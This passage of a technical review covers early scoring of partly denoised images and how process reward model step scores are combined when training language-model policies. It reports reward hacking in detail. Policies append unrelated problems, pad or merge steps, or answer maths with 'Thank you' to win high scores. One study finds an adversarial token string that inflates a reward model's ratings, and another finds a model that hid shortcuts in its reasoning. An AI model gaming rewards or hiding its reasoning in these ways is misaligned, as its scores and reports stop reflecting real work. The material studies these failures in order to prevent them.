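| One random picture | 0.3114 | 22.89 | 1.163 |
| Best earlier method | 0.3331 | 23.59 | 1.534 |
| Pruning with the original scorer | 0.3338 | 23.63 | 1.582 |
| Pruning with NARF | 0.3349 | 23.72 | 1.820 |
| Pruning with NARF and Repel | 0.3443 | 23.67 | 1.843 |

NARF raised the gain over a random picture by 57% for ImageReward, but by only 12% for PickScore and 5% for HPSv2.1. For HPSv2.1, Repel helped much more than better early scoring did. Yu and colleagues say their full method gains about twice as much as the best existing one. In their main comparison, which used another set of prompts, the ratio was 1.8 for ImageReward, 1.5 for HPSv2.1 and 1.1 for PickScore. These figures show that the search finds higher-scoring pictures, which people may or may not prefer.

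### Scoring the noisy state itself

Some scorers take the noisy state itself as input instead of a preview. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces one called the Latent Reward Model (LRM). It is built from the generator's denoising network, which already takes noisy states, the noise level and the prompt as input. The LRM condenses the network's internal features into one vector and the prompt into another, and its score depends on how closely the directions of the two vectors match.

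The training data is Pick-a-Pic, a collection of picture pairs in which people marked the one they preferred. The team adds the same amount of noise to both pictures in a pair and trains the LRM with the usual pairwise loss. Each noisy pair keeps the label people gave the finished pair, as with truncated chat replies.

This label may be wrong for the noisy pair. People may have preferred a picture for its fine detail even though it matched the prompt less well, and heavy noise hides the detail but leaves the mismatch visible. Such conflicts are common, since in over 70% of pairs the preferred picture scored lower on an automatic measure of either beauty or match with the prompt.

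The team therefore kept only pairs in which the preferred picture matched the prompt at least as well as the other on two automatic measures and was not much less attractive on a third. This cut the data from about 512,000 pairs to 169,000. When the team used the LRM to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, the filter raised the generator's GenEval score from 45.7 to 48.4. A stricter rule, which also required the preferred picture to be at least as attractive, gave a score of 45.8 because the LRM then gave too much weight to beauty. The choice of filter therefore also affects which pictures the LRM scores highly.

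#### Uncertainty that grows with noise

DiNa-LRM, a later model from Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, keeps all the labels but treats them as less certain when there is more noise. It predicts that people prefer picture A to picture B with probability

P = Φ( (r(A) − r(B)) / √(2(kσ² + s²)) ),

where r is the score, σ is the noise level from 0 to 1, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the scaled gap into a probability. The researchers set k to 2 and s, the uncertainty for clean pictures, to 0.1. A score gap of 0.2 then means a 92% preference for a clean pair, 60% at a noise level of 0.4 and 55% at 0.8.

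The formula widens the uncertainty equally for every picture with the same amount of noise, even if a cartoon's outcome is already clear and a painting's is not. The model can also offset this widening by spreading its scores further apart. Between noise levels of 0.01 and 0.8, the denominator grows about elevenfold, but the average gap between preferred and rejected pictures also grows fivefold, from 0.27 to 1.41. At these average gaps, the probability assigned to the preferred picture falls only from 97% to 81%. Liu and colleagues report no calibration error, so it is unknown whether these probabilities match actual preferences.

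Widening the uncertainty instead of keeping it fixed raised average ranking accuracy on four sets of human preferences from 70.7% to 71.5%. Combining the model's features from three noise levels raised the average from 70.4% to 72.5%.

#### Accuracy at different noise levels

*DRM* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar scorer, also called DRM, that uses most of the Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium network. The scorer was trained on 1.4 million labelled pairs, again with noise added to finished pictures. The next table shows how often each scorer agreed with people about which picture was better. Timesteps run from 0 for a clean picture to 1,000 for pure noise.

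| Scorer | Test pictures | 0 | 200 | 400 | 500 | 750 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRM on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Pick-a-Pic | 65.5% | 67.2% | – | – | – |
| LRM on Stable Diffusion XL | Pick-a-Pic | 67.4% | 69.3% | – | – | – |
| DiNa-LRM | HPDv3 | – | – | 75.0% | – | – |
| DRM | HPDv3 | 74.0% | – | – | 73.0% | 65.1% |

DRM's accuracy drops by only one point at timestep 500, but by nearly nine at 750. If the steps are evenly spaced, timestep 750 comes a quarter of the way through a run, which is about when it would be useful for a search to start dropping candidates. Zhang and colleagues call DRM's accuracy "remarkably robust" and its scores reliable throughout denoising. That is fair for timesteps up to 500, but too strong for the noisier steps early in the run.

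The LRM does slightly better with a little noise than with none. DiNa-LRM's average accuracy also peaks at noise levels of about 0.3 to 0.7 and falls on either side. The denoising network learned from noisy pictures, so its features are probably more useful when the input contains some noise. These results don't mean that an unfinished picture is easier to judge than a finished one.

Liu and colleagues use this effect to score finished pictures by first adding noise to them. They also checked whether the choice of random noise affects the result. Over ten draws for each pair, the less common verdict appeared 2.3% of the time at a noise level of 0.4 and 6.3% of the time at 0.8. The verdicts are therefore consistent, but this test doesn't measure whether they are correct.

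All these tests start from finished pictures that people have compared. A search has to rank partly generated candidates from the same generator and prompt, which may differ much less than those pictures do. DRM's search is the most direct evidence on that task. At each of 50 steps, the generator produces several possible next states, and the search continues from the one that DRM scores highest. With six candidates per step, the average ImageReward score rose from 1.01 to 1.15, while the time per picture rose from 2.9 to 9.8 seconds. Zhang and colleagues do not compare this with using the same time to generate about three complete pictures and keeping the one a scorer rates highest.

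There is also indirect evidence that the LRM's scores are useful at high noise. When its developers trained a generator using scores from only timesteps 750 to 950, it improved almost as much as with scores from all timesteps.

### Small predictors inside the generator

Some predictors are much smaller because they only use signals that the generator has already computed. *Diffusion Probe* uses the attention maps that link words of the prompt to parts of the picture. Within the first few steps, the map for an object's word usually has a compact bright region if the object is going to appear, and tends to be scattered if it will be missing. In one example, the prompt described a child surrounded by building blocks, but the map for the blocks was scattered at step 5 and the finished picture had none.

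A small neural network learned to predict the finished picture's ImageReward score from these maps. Its developers trained it on pictures for 15,000 captions and tested it on pictures for another 5,000. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and final scores in runs of 25 steps.

| Generator | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
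| FLUX.1-dev | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Prediction is weak at step 1, improves sharply by step 5 and levels off around step 10. It may be even weaker at step 1 than these correlations suggest. With Stable Diffusion XL, the predictor ranked a picture from the better half above one from the worse half only 53% of the time, although a correlation of 0.49 would normally correspond to about 73%.

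The later correlations probably overstate how useful the predictor is for choosing a seed. They pool pictures from many prompts, which can raise a correlation, and the developers chose test pictures to cover a wide range of quality. When the predictor picked one of ten seeds for the same prompt at step 5, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.71 to 0.82 with Stable Diffusion XL, but only from 1.02 to 1.06 with FLUX.1-dev. In Yu and colleagues' tests, which used different prompts, finishing six FLUX.1-dev pictures and keeping the best raised the score by 0.39.

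The prediction takes only 0.05 seconds, but the generator still has to run all ten seeds to step 5. The whole selection took 43 seconds, compared with 147 seconds for finishing all ten pictures. The generator could finish nearly three pictures in 43 seconds, which might well be a better use of the time.

#### Near-perfect predictions

*Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports much stronger results with a predictor called Probe-Select. It reads activations in the denoising network, some of which show the outlines of objects while the picture is still mostly noise. Its developers trained separate versions to predict eight automatic scores. The next table shows rank correlations for four of these scores on images generated by FLUX.1-dev.

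| Score to predict | 10% of the run | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| PickScore | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| CLIPScore (match with the prompt) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Aesthetic score | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The predictor's training data covered only 20% to 60% of the run, so 10% was outside its training range. The jump between 10% and 20% therefore may not mark when the picture becomes predictable.

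Stopping four of five seeds 20% of the way through the run uses 36% (0.2 + 0.8/5) of the computation needed to finish all five. This raised the average ImageReward score from 0.49 for a random seed to 1.59 with Stable Diffusion 2, and from 1.12 to 1.83 with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

These gains are surprisingly large. If the scores of five seeds are normally distributed, even always picking the best one raises the average by only 1.16 standard deviations. A gain of 1.10 would require a standard deviation of at least 0.95 among pictures for the same caption. Diffusion Probe also used MS-COCO captions and chose from ten seeds, but it gained only 0.04 and 0.11. The generators mostly differed, and activations may contain more information than attention maps, but it is unclear whether these differences explain so wide a gap. Until someone runs both predictors on the same seeds, a correlation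 of 0.99 is doubtful evidence of what early selection can achieve.

### Inherited faults

NARF, Diffusion Probe and Probe-Select all treat another scorer's final verdict as the truth. Training them better brings them closer to that verdict, including where it is wrong. Fan and colleagues found that ImageReward picked the correct finished picture in 66% of pairs that tested the positions of objects. A perfect prediction of ImageReward's verdict would therefore also be right 66% of the time. A predictor that agreed with ImageReward on 70% of pairs, with errors unrelated to ImageReward's own, would be right in

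0.70 × 0.66 + 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.56

of cases, which is only a little better than chance.

Yu and colleagues show that their search exposes faults in the scorers, such as a preference for busy backgrounds and figures with large heads. The scorers also often ignore negation, as in a prompt for a metal bed frame "with no mattress on it". NARF can correct a preference for pictures that look sharp too early, but it will keep any preference that the original scorer also shows when judging finished pictures.

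Probe-Select's results depend on which score it is trained to predict. With Stable Diffusion 2, the version trained to predict ImageReward picked pictures with an average ImageReward score of 1.59. A version trained to predict BLIP-ITM, which measures how well a picture matches its caption, picked pictures that averaged only 1.09 on ImageReward but had a higher CLIPScore, at 33.96 against 33.50.

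LRM, DiNa-LRM and DRM learn from people's choices, so no single automatic scorer limits them, but they can still learn unwanted preferences. A generator trained for a long time with DiNa-LRM as the reward drifted towards an anime style and added people who were not in the prompt. Liu and colleagues also found that DiNa-LRM tends to favour attractive pictures over plainer ones that follow the prompt more closely.

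### Moving to another generator

A scorer that reads noisy states depends on how the generator compresses pictures. The LRM's developers built one version from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and used it to train two other generators. GenEval scores rose from 48.6 to 56.0 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses the same image encoder, but fell from 49.4 to 40.9 for Stable Diffusion XL, which uses a different one. The same numbers in a compressed picture represent different image content under the two encoders, so the LRM's scores were misleading for Stable Diffusion XL. Liu and colleagues' recipe also works with Stable Diffusion XL, FLUX.1-dev and Z-Image-Turbo, but each needs its own trained scorer unless it shares an encoder with another model.

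NARF transfers better because its inputs are decoded previews, which are ordinary images. At step 7, the version trained on FLUX.1-dev raised τ from 0.253 to 0.351 with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and from 0.274 to 0.361 with Stable Diffusion XL. These gains are about 60% of its gain on FLUX.1-dev itself. Diffusion Probe, also trained on FLUX.1-dev, transferred fairly well too, with a rank correlation of 0.70 on Stable Diffusion XL at step 5.

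Changing the sampler, the procedure that turns the network's predictions into steps, could also make a scorer less reliable. Diffusion Probe's correlations on simple prompts stayed between 0.72 and 0.74 when it was tested 20% of the way through runs of 10, 25 or 50 steps. Switching from a deterministic sampler to a random one is a bigger change than altering the number of steps, because the same state can then lead to different pictures. NARF's labels come from one deterministic run each, so they do not measure how much the outcome would vary under a random sampler.

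### What the noise has not settled

With a random sampler, the unfinished image only partly determines the final one. If the current state determines a share s of the variance in final scores, no prediction from that state can have a correlation above √s with them. When s is one half, the limit is about 0.71. Fan and colleagues' test with fresh noise showed that much of the outcome can still be undetermined after the second of ten steps. Training a scorer on noisy states cannot remove that uncertainty, and at best the scorer will learn the average outcome for each state.

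A deterministic sampler has no such limit in principle, but a predictor's correlation can still level off because its input omits relevant information. The two studies of FLUX.1-dev suggest that this happens. The table compares Kendall's τ at equal fractions of the run.

| Share of steps completed | Diffusion Probe | NARF |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.410 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.645 |
| 60% | 0.63 | 0.736 |

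Diffusion Probe's figures pool many prompts, so its early lead probably comes partly from separating easy prompts from hard ones. Its agreement then stops improving around step 10, while NARF's keeps rising as the preview becomes clearer, so this plateau probably reflects the limits of attention maps, which show where objects will go but little about texture or finish. A system could use the maps for a first selection and previews for later ones, but neither study tested this.

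## How step scores are combined and what that rewards

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, and a developer who trains a policy on these scores has to choose a rule for combining them. Even if every score is accurate, each rule gives the policy some way to earn more reward without solving more problems. In their survey, Liu and colleagues report that the advantage of PRMs is less clear in training than in choosing among finished solutions, and that PRMs can suffer from severe reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing the task better. They link this to noisy step scores, but experiments with different rules show that the rule itself often contributes too.

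### What four simple rules reward

The table applies four common rules to five invented responses, with step scores between 0 and 1.

| Response | Step scores | Sum | Average | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five sound steps | 0.8 each | 4.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The same work split into ten steps | 0.8 each | 8.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Four steps, the third wrong | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 3.0 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
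| The same four and six trivial steps | one 0, nine 1s | 9.0 | 0.90 | 0 | 1 |
| One harmless remark | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Adding up step scores rewards extra steps, so splitting the same work into twice as many steps doubles the reward if each step scores the same. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer runs or delay finishing. If scores can be negative, the incentive may reverse, since a policy that stops early avoids further losses.

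Averaging the step scores removes the reward for splitting sound work into more steps, but it lets easy steps dilute a mistake. Adding six trivial steps raises the flawed solution's score from 0.75 to 0.90, above the score for the five sound steps. Dai and colleagues had to guard against the same kind of padding in code.

When a solution's score is the minimum of its step scores, padding can't hide a wrong step. But each added step is another chance of a low score, so the rule favours short answers, and a harmless remark that solves nothing can score higher than five sound steps. If each step has an independent 95% chance of passing, all the steps in a ten-step solution pass only about 60% of the time.

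Using only the last step's score rewards a good ending, so an earlier error goes unpenalized unless the process reward model (PRM) marks every step after it as wrong. If the PRM instead estimates the probability of success, its last score predicts whether the final answer is right, which is what an outcome reward model does.

These incentives matter less in best-of-N, where the scores don't affect what the policy writes, than in training, which shifts the policy towards whatever the rule for combining step scores rewards.

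### Three exploits in ScalePRM

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tried several rules with one PRM and found a different way of cheating for each of three weaknesses. Their PRM explains and judges each step, then gives a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. They used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the policy writes a group of solutions to each problem, 16 in this case, and each solution's credit is

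(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

The simplest reward used only the PRM's final verdict, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The policy learned to attempt the given problem and then append an unrelated problem that it could solve. The PRM based its verdict on the appended problem and output yes. The reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on MATH500 and AIME fell to almost zero. Three format rules stopped this: a response had to contain exactly one answer section and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer. Any other response received a reward of 0.

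The next reward added an average. If the PRM marked k of n steps correct and gave the verdict y, the solution earned

0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y.

The policy responded by splitting its work into needless steps. In one example, a solution had 19 steps after 80 steps of training and 39 after 270, with simple additions spread over several calculations. If one step is wrong in each version, the extra steps raise the first term only from 0.379 to 0.390. But when all 16 solutions get the same verdict, their rewards differ only in this term, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the difference. No format rule prevented the splitting. This reward gave the lowest accuracy of the four that used the PRM.

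Rahman and colleagues also tried keeping a solution's positive credit only on steps marked correct and its negative credit only on steps marked wrong. This "selective advantage" led to even more splitting, because the PRM found few errors in very long solutions.

Another reward gave each of a solution's K steps +1/K if correct and −1/K if wrong, then subtracted the group's average step reward from every step. The policy merged whole solutions into a single step. Without the subtraction, ten correct steps and one correct step would both total 1. With an average of 0.1, ten correct steps total 10 × (0.1 − 0.1) = 0, while a single correct step gets 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

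The paper describes the merging, and the splitting under selective advantage, as problems in runs without "step penalties", which implies that penalties tied to the number of steps controlled them. With its exploits under control, selective advantage averaged 44.0% accuracy across MATH500 and two years of AIME, compared with 41.1% for the final verdict alone and 38% for training on the true answers. A three-point lead in this average is equivalent to about three of the 60 AIME problems, so the advantage of using the step scores explicitly is uncertain.

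### Crediting the weakest step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) argues that summing step rewards is the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs. In reinforcement learning, a step normally gets credit for its own reward plus all later ones. The table shows how this affected one nine-step response from the paper's training. The first three steps only plan the solution, and the PRM gave negative scores to the incorrect steps.

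| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM score | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| Credit by sum | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Credit by minimum | −0.14 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.27 | −0.32 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.05 |

Summing the step scores makes planning more likely and every attempt at a solution less likely, including the correct fourth step, so the policy learns to plan without solving anything. Taking the minimum makes all steps less likely, as they would be if the policy were trained on the wrong final answer, and the probability of the first wrong step falls the most.

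The method, called PURE, approximates a minimum by multiplying each score rᵢ by a weight before adding up:

weightᵢ = exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T).

Low scores get large weights, and as T approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest score. The example uses T = 1, but the training runs used T = 0.1, which comes closer to taking only the lowest score.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the policy, training on the sum of step scores collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. Training on the minimum step score stayed stable for more than 200 training steps and reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on true answers. It also matched the accuracy of training on answers in about 30% as many steps. This is strong evidence against the plain sum, but what the sum favours may not explain all of the damage.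 The sum also produces much larger credits, which can destabilise training by themselves.

Using the minimum step score also had a weakness, which appeared at about training step 270. The policy began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing, and the PRM scored these replies highly. A PRM scores steps from left to right without information about whether anything follows, so it treats an irrelevant pleasantry as a harmless opening. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that used only the PRM.

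They also reproduced the merging exploit. When they subtracted an average reward for each step, responses with more steps lost more, and the policy ended up writing one very long step. Subtracting the average for each token rather than each step removed this bias.

To fix the empty replies, they added a reward for the right answer on 800 of the 8,000 training problems. Training then stayed stable, and average accuracy rose from 49.3% to 53.3%. Almost all of that gain comes from AMC23, a set of 40 problems, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. Without AMC23, the average rose only from 45.4% to 46.0%. These results therefore support adding some true answers more for stability than for accuracy.

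However, training collapsed at step 365 in a Qwen2.5-7B run with double the weight on the PRM's rewards. The policy had started to produce long, repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer, so they still earned the reward for a correct answer.

### Rewards that cancel out

Potential-based shaping, an older method, pays for changes in a score instead of the score itself. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999 in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It adds the following to the ordinary reward for moving from state s to state s′:

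F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The potential Φ can be any function that scores states. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward is worth for each step of delay. For a language model, the state is the problem and the text so far, so a PRM's score could serve as Φ.

Klassen (2016), in lecture slides of the same title, illustrates the method with a bicycle that must reach a goal. Each move earns −1, and a developer adds a bonus of 3 for each move toward the goal. Going forward and back then earns (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1, so riding in circles forever earns more than reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm saw a simulated bicycle do this in 1998. If the developer also subtracts 3 for each move away from the goal, the round trip earns −2, as it did without the bonus.

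The same cancellation happens over a whole run. Suppose γ = 1, the scores of successive prefixes are 0.5, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9, and the potential drops to 0 at the end. The added rewards are +0.2, −0.3, +0.5 and −0.9, which total −0.5. In general, for a run of N steps,

Σ γⁱ [γΦ(sᵢ₊₁) − Φ(sᵢ)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀),

with the sum running from i = 0 to N − 1. Every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so splitting or padding a solution cannot change the total. The starting potential is the same whatever the policy does. If the final potential is zero, no choice of steps affects the added total.

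A policy is then best for the shaped task if and only if it is best for the original one. The theorem requires the added reward to have exactly this form, with the same γ as the task, and if γ = 1, every run must eventually end. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other added reward may change which policy is best. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that the guarantee therefore does not cover Eureka or Text2Reward, two systems in which language models write general reward functions. It recommends using a potential unless there is an explicit reason not to.

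*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows why the final state needs special treatment. In its example, an agent can finish in a state with reward 0 and potential 1,000, or in one with reward 100 and potential 10. The shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the state with reward 0 scores higher whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10. Setting both final potentials to zero restores the right order. The same applies wherever a run stops, including at a time limit.

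#### Why a bad potential only costs time

Let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. Shaping changes it to

Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Shaping subtracts the same potential from the value of every action available in a state. If two possible next steps are worth 0.6 and 0.3 and a bad scorer gives the current prefix a potential of 0.9, their shaped values are −0.3 and −0.6, so the better step is still ahead by 0.3.

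Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial estimates are based on the potential Φ. An inaccurate potential therefore acts like a bad first guess, which experience gradually corrects. A terrible potential can still slow learning and waste exploration, according to course slides from Brown University (2024). The ideal potential is the value function itself, because the shaped values of the best actions are then all zero and there is little left to learn.

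The guarantee also holds when the potential changes during training, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out. A developer could therefore keep retraining a PRM on the current policy's output without changing the goal.

### Where language-model training breaks the conditions

Shaping can preserve a goal only if a separate final reward, such as a check of the answer, defines that goal. When a PRM supplies the only reward, proper shaping gives every response to a problem the same total, −Φ(problem), so the policy has nothing to learn from. Shaping therefore could not have fixed the runs in which Cheng and colleagues used only a PRM.

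A method can also handle the final state incorrectly. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a reward model's score for the reasoning so far as the potential. It sets the potential to zero for the problem before any reasoning, but not for the finished response, so the added rewards sum to the finished response's score. The paper states a theorem that the best policy stays the same, but Grześ shows that this term must be zero for that to hold. If two responses reach the right answer and the reward model scores them 0.4 and 0.9, they earn the same original reward, but the second earns more under the new one. That may be desirable if the aim is better reasoning, but errors in the reward model can then change what the policy learns.

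GRPO causes a further problem because the theorem applies to plain sums of rewards, and GRPO normalises each reward using the average and standard deviation of its group. These depend on the other responses in the group, so a normalised reward no longer has the form that cancels. *TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a difference between two scores but normalises it over the group, so the theorem does not cover its method.

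TACO trains a model that answers questions about pictures and can run code, for example to enlarge a detail. The model must answer once before the code runs and again afterwards. A checker scores each answer 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and the reward for using the tool is the second score minus the first. Rewarding only the second answer would let the model earn the reward by writing its conclusion before using the tool. An early conclusion raises both scores, so it doesn't increase the difference.

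With a single difference, however, a model could in principle earn more by giving a wrong answer before the tool call when it could have given the right one. A model that is wrong before the call and right afterwards earns 2, while one that is right both times earns 0. Full shaping would penalize the earlier steps for the wrong first answer, but TACO applies the difference to the whole response.

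The theorem applies to the best possible policy, which a few hundred training steps will rarely reach. Language-model training also commonly penalises moving far from the original policy. Two potentials with the same best policy can therefore lead to different models when training stops.

### Paying for gains in an image preview

Score differences suit image generators because every step has a preview that can be scored. Flow-GRPO, which applies GRPO to flow models, instead gives every step of a run the same credit, based on the finished picture. If an early step gets an object's colour wrong and a later one corrects it, a good final score rewards both steps.

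*Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (Savani, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) instead credits each step with the change in the preview's score. If successive previews score 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9, the three steps are credited with 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3. These credits add up to the final score minus the first one. All runs in a group start from the same noise, so their totals differ only in the score of the finished picture, which is what training is meant to improve.

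Although the totals match, the method is not equivalent to training on the final score, because each step gets credit only for its own gain. A step that makes the preview worse is penalized even if it allows a larger improvement later. Savani and colleagues cite a proof that such greedy learning can be nearly optimal if gains shrink as the picture progresses and never turn negative, but they do not verify these conditions, and some gains in their own runs are negative. They also tried giving steps partial credit for later gains, which did not help.

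The paper compares stepwise gains with Flow-GRPO by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore as the reward and measuring the result on GenEval. At the generator's usual guidance setting, which controls how strongly the prompt influences the picture, the score rose from 0.63 to 0.71 with stepwise gains and to 0.68 with Flow-GRPO. With guidance off, both methods reached 0.60. Stepwise gains mainly speed up training, reaching a given reward in a half to a third as many iterations. The paper reports that each iteration takes 1.8 to 2.4 times as long, although its timings for ImageReward show generation taking almost four times as long. Overall, it reports a saving of 20% to 40% in total time.

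The method needs previews clear enough for the reward model to score, and ordinary reward models often score early previews poorly. Savani and colleagues therefore run five quick denoising steps from each noisy state, which gives a clearer preview than the usual single step. They report in the main text that one to three steps give noisy scores that harm training, but their appendix test found similar results with two, five and eight steps, so it is unsettled how clear the previews need to be.

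An error in one preview's score raises one step's gain and lowers the next by the same amount, so it moves credit between those steps without changing the total. If a scorer consistently gives higher scores to previews that look finished early, such as flat cartoons, training will reward the early steps that produce them. The largest gains come in the first steps, and the method is designed to preserve their size, so the least readable previews have the most influence. Rescaling the gains separately at each step would reduce that influence, but it slowed training in the team's tests.

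Zhang and colleagues avoid previews by using DRM, their scorer for noisy states. The generator produces several possible next states from one shared state, and each earns credit according to how its DRM score compares with the others'. Subtracting the shared state's score would not change their order, because it is the same for every candidate. Ordinary GRPO needed 2.5 times as many steps to converge and reached a lower reward. But the training reward and this comparison both used DRM's scores, so the faster rise could partly reflect the generator learning DRM's mistakes faster.

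## Training a policy on step scores

When a policy trains only on scores from a process reward model (PRM), it can reach a nearly perfect score while solving almost no problems. In one recent experiment, a small policy learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions when trained on one PRM, and a single sentence with no mathematics when trained on another. Training has gone better when the reward also depends on the final answer, or at least requires one. Google found a related problem after penalising a model's written reasoning. The model wrote less about its shortcuts but did not take fewer of them.

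### Which edits change the score

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested PRMs from two developers before training a policy on them. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for errors, so they used a solution's lowest step score as the reward. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, which has versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, estimates the chance of success, so they used the last step's score.

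For the first test, GPT-4o edited problems and solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways. Four edits changed only the wording or order of a solution, which a good scorer should ignore. The other four changed or removed the question, or added an unsupported assumption. In one example, a question about Jeff's 3-mile walk to work became a question about the length of a rope, but the solution about Jeff stayed the same.

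| Edit | Average change: Qwen's PRM | Skywork's 7B PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Solution made shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Sentences reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unsupported assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question swapped for another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

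Rewording changed the great majority of scores by less than 0.1. The PRMs differed more on the harmful edits. Skywork's PRM lowered its score only slightly for an unsupported assumption. Qwen's usually lowered its score a lot, but still gave some of these solutions high scores.

The results for swapped questions are harder to interpret. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork's PRM reliably penalises the swap, typically by about 0.8, while Qwen's largely fails to detect it. But the average drop is larger for Qwen's PRM. If every score either stayed the same or fell by 0.8, Skywork's average change of −0.20 would mean that its PRM penalised only a quarter of the swaps. Scores that were already low could not fall much further, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

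Removing the question lowered the score from Qwen's PRM by only 0.07, which is clearer evidence that the PRM makes little use of the question in some cases. Yet changing the question's numbers lowered the score by 0.85. Both results would make sense if the PRM mainly detects contradictions. A solution that uses 3 miles contradicts a question that gives 8, but removing the question leaves no such contradiction to detect.

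Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs are "fluency detectors" rather than reasoning verifiers. That is too strong for Qwen's PRM, whose scores changed sharply in response to changed numbers and unsupported assumptions. The edits left the text fluent, so this test cannot measure how much either PRM depends on fluency.

### Text optimised to raise the score

In the second test, the researchers looked for the worst case. They used each PRM's internal calculations to search for a token sequence that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions to AIME 2024 problems, then added the same sequence to eight solutions to AIME 2025 problems. The table gives average scores with 100 added tokens.

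| PRM | AIME 2024: before | After | AIME 2025: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Skywork, 7B | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Qwen, 7B | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

A sequence found by search made the smaller Skywork PRM give flawed solutions almost the maximum score, and it also worked on problems that the search had not used. It was much harder to make the larger PRM overrate flawed solutions. Size may explain the difference, but two models and eight solutions per test are too few to be sure.

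The search failed completely on Qwen's PRM. Tiwari and colleagues credit the minimum rule, since raising one step's score does not help if another stays low. The search may also have failed because almost any foreign text added to the AIME 2024 solutions lowered this PRM's score. A single added token cut the average from 0.66 to 0.36. But Qwen's PRM proved easy to exploit in training, where the policy did not have to raise the score of a flawed solution and could avoid writing one.

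### Two ways to earn a high score

In the training test, the team used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems. The reward came only from a PRM, with no check of the answer.

| PRM | Average score | Accuracy on AIME 2024 | What the policy learned to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | never above 3–4% | elaborate but flawed reasoning |
| Qwen, 7B | reached 1.0 within 100 training steps | fell to 0% | one sentence with no mathematics |

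Tiwari and colleagues summarise the results as scores above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but the score of 1.0 comes from the run with Qwen's PRM.

In that run, the policy ended up answering every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence would be a good opening for a solution, and because it contains no error, a PRM that measures correctness so far should give it a high score. The mistake was to use a score meant for unfinished work as the whole reward for a finished reply. The same weakness led Cheng and colleagues' policy to reply "Thank you" to mathematics problems.

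The Skywork run is a different kind of failure because that PRM is supposed to predict success. Its average score was above 0.8 while the policy's accuracy was at most 4%, so it overestimated success by more than 0.75. PRMs are often overconfident on ordinary solutions too, but training makes this worse by steering the policy towards solutions that the PRM overrates. The reward in this run was the score at the last step, so the PRM in effect acted as an outcome reward model. The run is therefore evidence more about the danger of learned rewards in general than about scoring each step.

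#### How much of the gain is style

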